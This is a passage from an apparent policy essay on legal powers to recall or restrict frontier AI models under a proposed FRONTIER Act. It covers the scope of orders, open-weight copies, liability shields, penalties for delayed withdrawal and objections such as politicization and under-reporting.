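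The FRONTIER Act usefully requires the department, before making a finding, to apply any relevant technical methods the Secretary has published. A published scale for rating bypasses would therefore constrain final orders. But the duty wouldn't apply if the Secretary published no methods, so Congress would do better to require their publication by a fixed date.

### Scope, notice and fallback

An order can stop short of shutting down a whole model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, or forbid use of a model without specified safeguards. The government could have barred general access to Fable 5 until it had a better classifier, while letting approved partners keep using Mythos 5. If a new version introduced the fault, an order could cover only that version and let the developer roll back to an earlier one.

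The bill's rule on modified models is broader. Unless the order provides otherwise, it covers any model made by changing the original's weights, including by fine-tuning. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the original's output. This stops a developer from slightly retraining a banned model and releasing it under a new name, but the rule also covers corrected versions. The developer would have to ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary could take 14 days to answer. An order should therefore exempt corrected versions that pass a stated test.

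Each order would have to give the criteria for ending it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. Anthropic had no public list of such criteria in June. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so customers might learn nothing official during the first 45 days, when they most need to decide whether to wait or rewrite their software. A short public notice could identify the affected versions, the fallback and the date of the next decision without explaining how to exploit the fault.

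Some customers may depend on the model too much to lose it at once. A recall law could require developers to keep a tested older version ready and to register critical users, such as hospitals, who could keep limited access under supervision. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that found a dangerous fault might therefore need approval before disabling the model for those agencies. Congress could let the developer warn them immediately and suspend everyone else's access.

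### Open weights and foreign developers

An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A hosting company that had downloaded an open-weight model independently would probably not count as acting with the developer. So even if the order covered every compressed or fine-tuned version of the model, it could bind few of the people who run them.

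A workable power would let the government order commercial hosts and large repositories to stop offering specific model files. The order would list each file's hash and explain enough for hosts to identify modified copies. Developers should not be punished for copies they can't control. Since a takedown mostly stops casual users, the government would have to show that those users caused enough of the danger to justify the order.

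According to Mills, EU law also places the provider's duties on a deployer that substantially modifies another company's system, sells it under its own name or puts it to a high-risk use. Once the high-risk rules apply, such a deployer will have its own duty to correct or recall the product, even if the original developer does nothing.

A recall law can cover foreign developers and still be hard to enforce against them. The AI Act covers companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and generally requires non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. This gives the Commission someone to contact but no control over servers abroad. The FRONTIER Act likewise covers developers in foreign commerce, but a company with no American staff or assets could ignore its fines. To be effective against such a company, an order would have to bind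 the American cloud services and app stores that carry its models.

### Liability, delay and waiting for a rival

A recall power works better if companies don't fear that an early withdrawal will bring a surge of lawsuits over past harm, the floodgates effect in Ben-Shahar's model. Consumer product law already offers some protection. A company can report a possible defect to the CPSC while denying that one exists. Under the agency's Fast Track program, a company that is ready to start a recall within 20 working days can do so without CPSC staff making a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous.

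An AI law could copy both provisions and, like Rule 407, bar plaintiffs from using a quick withdrawal as proof of a defect. Injured users would keep their claims and could still use chat logs and other evidence. The protection should depend on speed, perhaps covering only withdrawals within, say, ten days of the first serious signal, so that a developer that waited for months would lose it.

Penalties for delay need the same starting point. In *Before It's Too Late*, companies investigate more slowly when the penalty runs from the day they identify a defect. Waymo appears to count its legal deadline from a board decision. The CPSC limits this problem by generally allowing ten working days for an investigation and requiring a report within 24 hours once the company has enough information. A popular chatbot produces far more complaints than a toaster, so the penalty could run from the day complaints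 or test results first cross a threshold that the developer set before release.

The fine also has to exceed what a company expects to gain by waiting. If a developer earns $5 million a day from a faulty model and a regulator has a 40% chance of later proving the delay, the fine must exceed $12.5 million per day of delay. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, with prison for willful violations. That gives companies a strong reason to obey, but because it applies only once an order exists, it doesn't penalize delay during the weeks when a developer knows of a fault and the government doesn't.

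Carmakers' recalls cluster in time, perhaps because carmakers that follow a rival's recall lose less market value than the one that goes first. If AI developers also wait for one another, a regulator could remove much of the benefit of waiting by publishing, for each recall, the dates of the first sign of the fault, the internal decision and the action. A developer that withdrew its model two days after a rival would then look bad if it had known of the fault for two months. The regulator could also publish formal recall notices together on a fixed day each month, so that no company stood out by filing first, while users still got immediate warnings. There is no good evidence yet that AI withdrawals cluster, so the monthly schedule can wait, but the dates are worth collecting anyway.

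### Objections and replies

**Officials could use the power against companies they dislike.** The Fable order lends weight to this objection. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* points out that Anthropic had every reason, on paper, to think it could release the model, but was in several bitter disputes with the administration. Just Security reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI".

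The best reply is that officials stopped Fable 5 without a recall law, so refusing to pass one doesn't protect anybody. A good statute could replace improvised powers with narrower ones. The FRONTIER Act is meant to do this by making its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. But it may leave a gap, because the June order cited foreign military intelligence, which a future Secretary could argue is a different ground. The reply is convincing only if the law closes that gap and brings in a judge within days.

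Courts may require some limits on a recall power. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines how restrictions on AI models could be challenged under the First Amendment's protection of speech, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. It concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers prepare for these challenges. A narrow order with written reasons should be easier to defend than a broad one without them.

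**Users could move to less safe models.** Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a faulty model causes 10 harmful events per million requests. After a withdrawal, 90% of its use moves to an older model that causes 2 per million, and 10% moves to an open model that has no safeguards and causes 40. The average falls to 5.8, so the withdrawal reduces harm. It would increase harm if more than about 21% of the use moved to the open model.

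That share is likely to be small when the developer offers a good fallback. Most of the software projects Kim studied stayed with the same developer after it retired a model. But people who want to do harm are more likely to seek out the unguarded model, and they matter most when the fault involves cybersecurity or biology. The objection is strong when an order removes a whole model over a minor bypass, but weak when it sends users back to a safe earlier version. Officials should have to estimate where users will go before they extend an order.

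**Companies could stop looking for faults or reporting them.** If a report can lead to a shutdown within hours, a developer has less reason to test its model or invite others to. Amazon's researchers told Anthropic what they had found, and the model was offline within days. Companies may already be reluctant to report. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not tell the EU's AI Office about a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. LawAI suggests that this may be partly due to uncertainty about which incidents the law covers, and that clearer rules and stronger incentives would help.

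Confidentiality can make companies less afraid to report defects. The CPSC generally may not publish a company's defect report until the agency has accepted a remedy or filed a complaint, unless public health requires it sooner. An AI regulator could treat early reports the same way until it or the developer confirmed a serious fault. This approach fits Cho and colleagues' finding that public investigations can lead carmakers to hide suspected defects.

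Independent evaluators are a second safeguard because they can report faults that a developer would prefer not to disclose. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would require them to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. This duty would be more effective under the FRONTIER Act, which would license evaluators and allow those licenses to be revoked. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves and developers could choose among them, so an evaluator that wants to be hired again would have a reason not to report a fault. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects these evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits.
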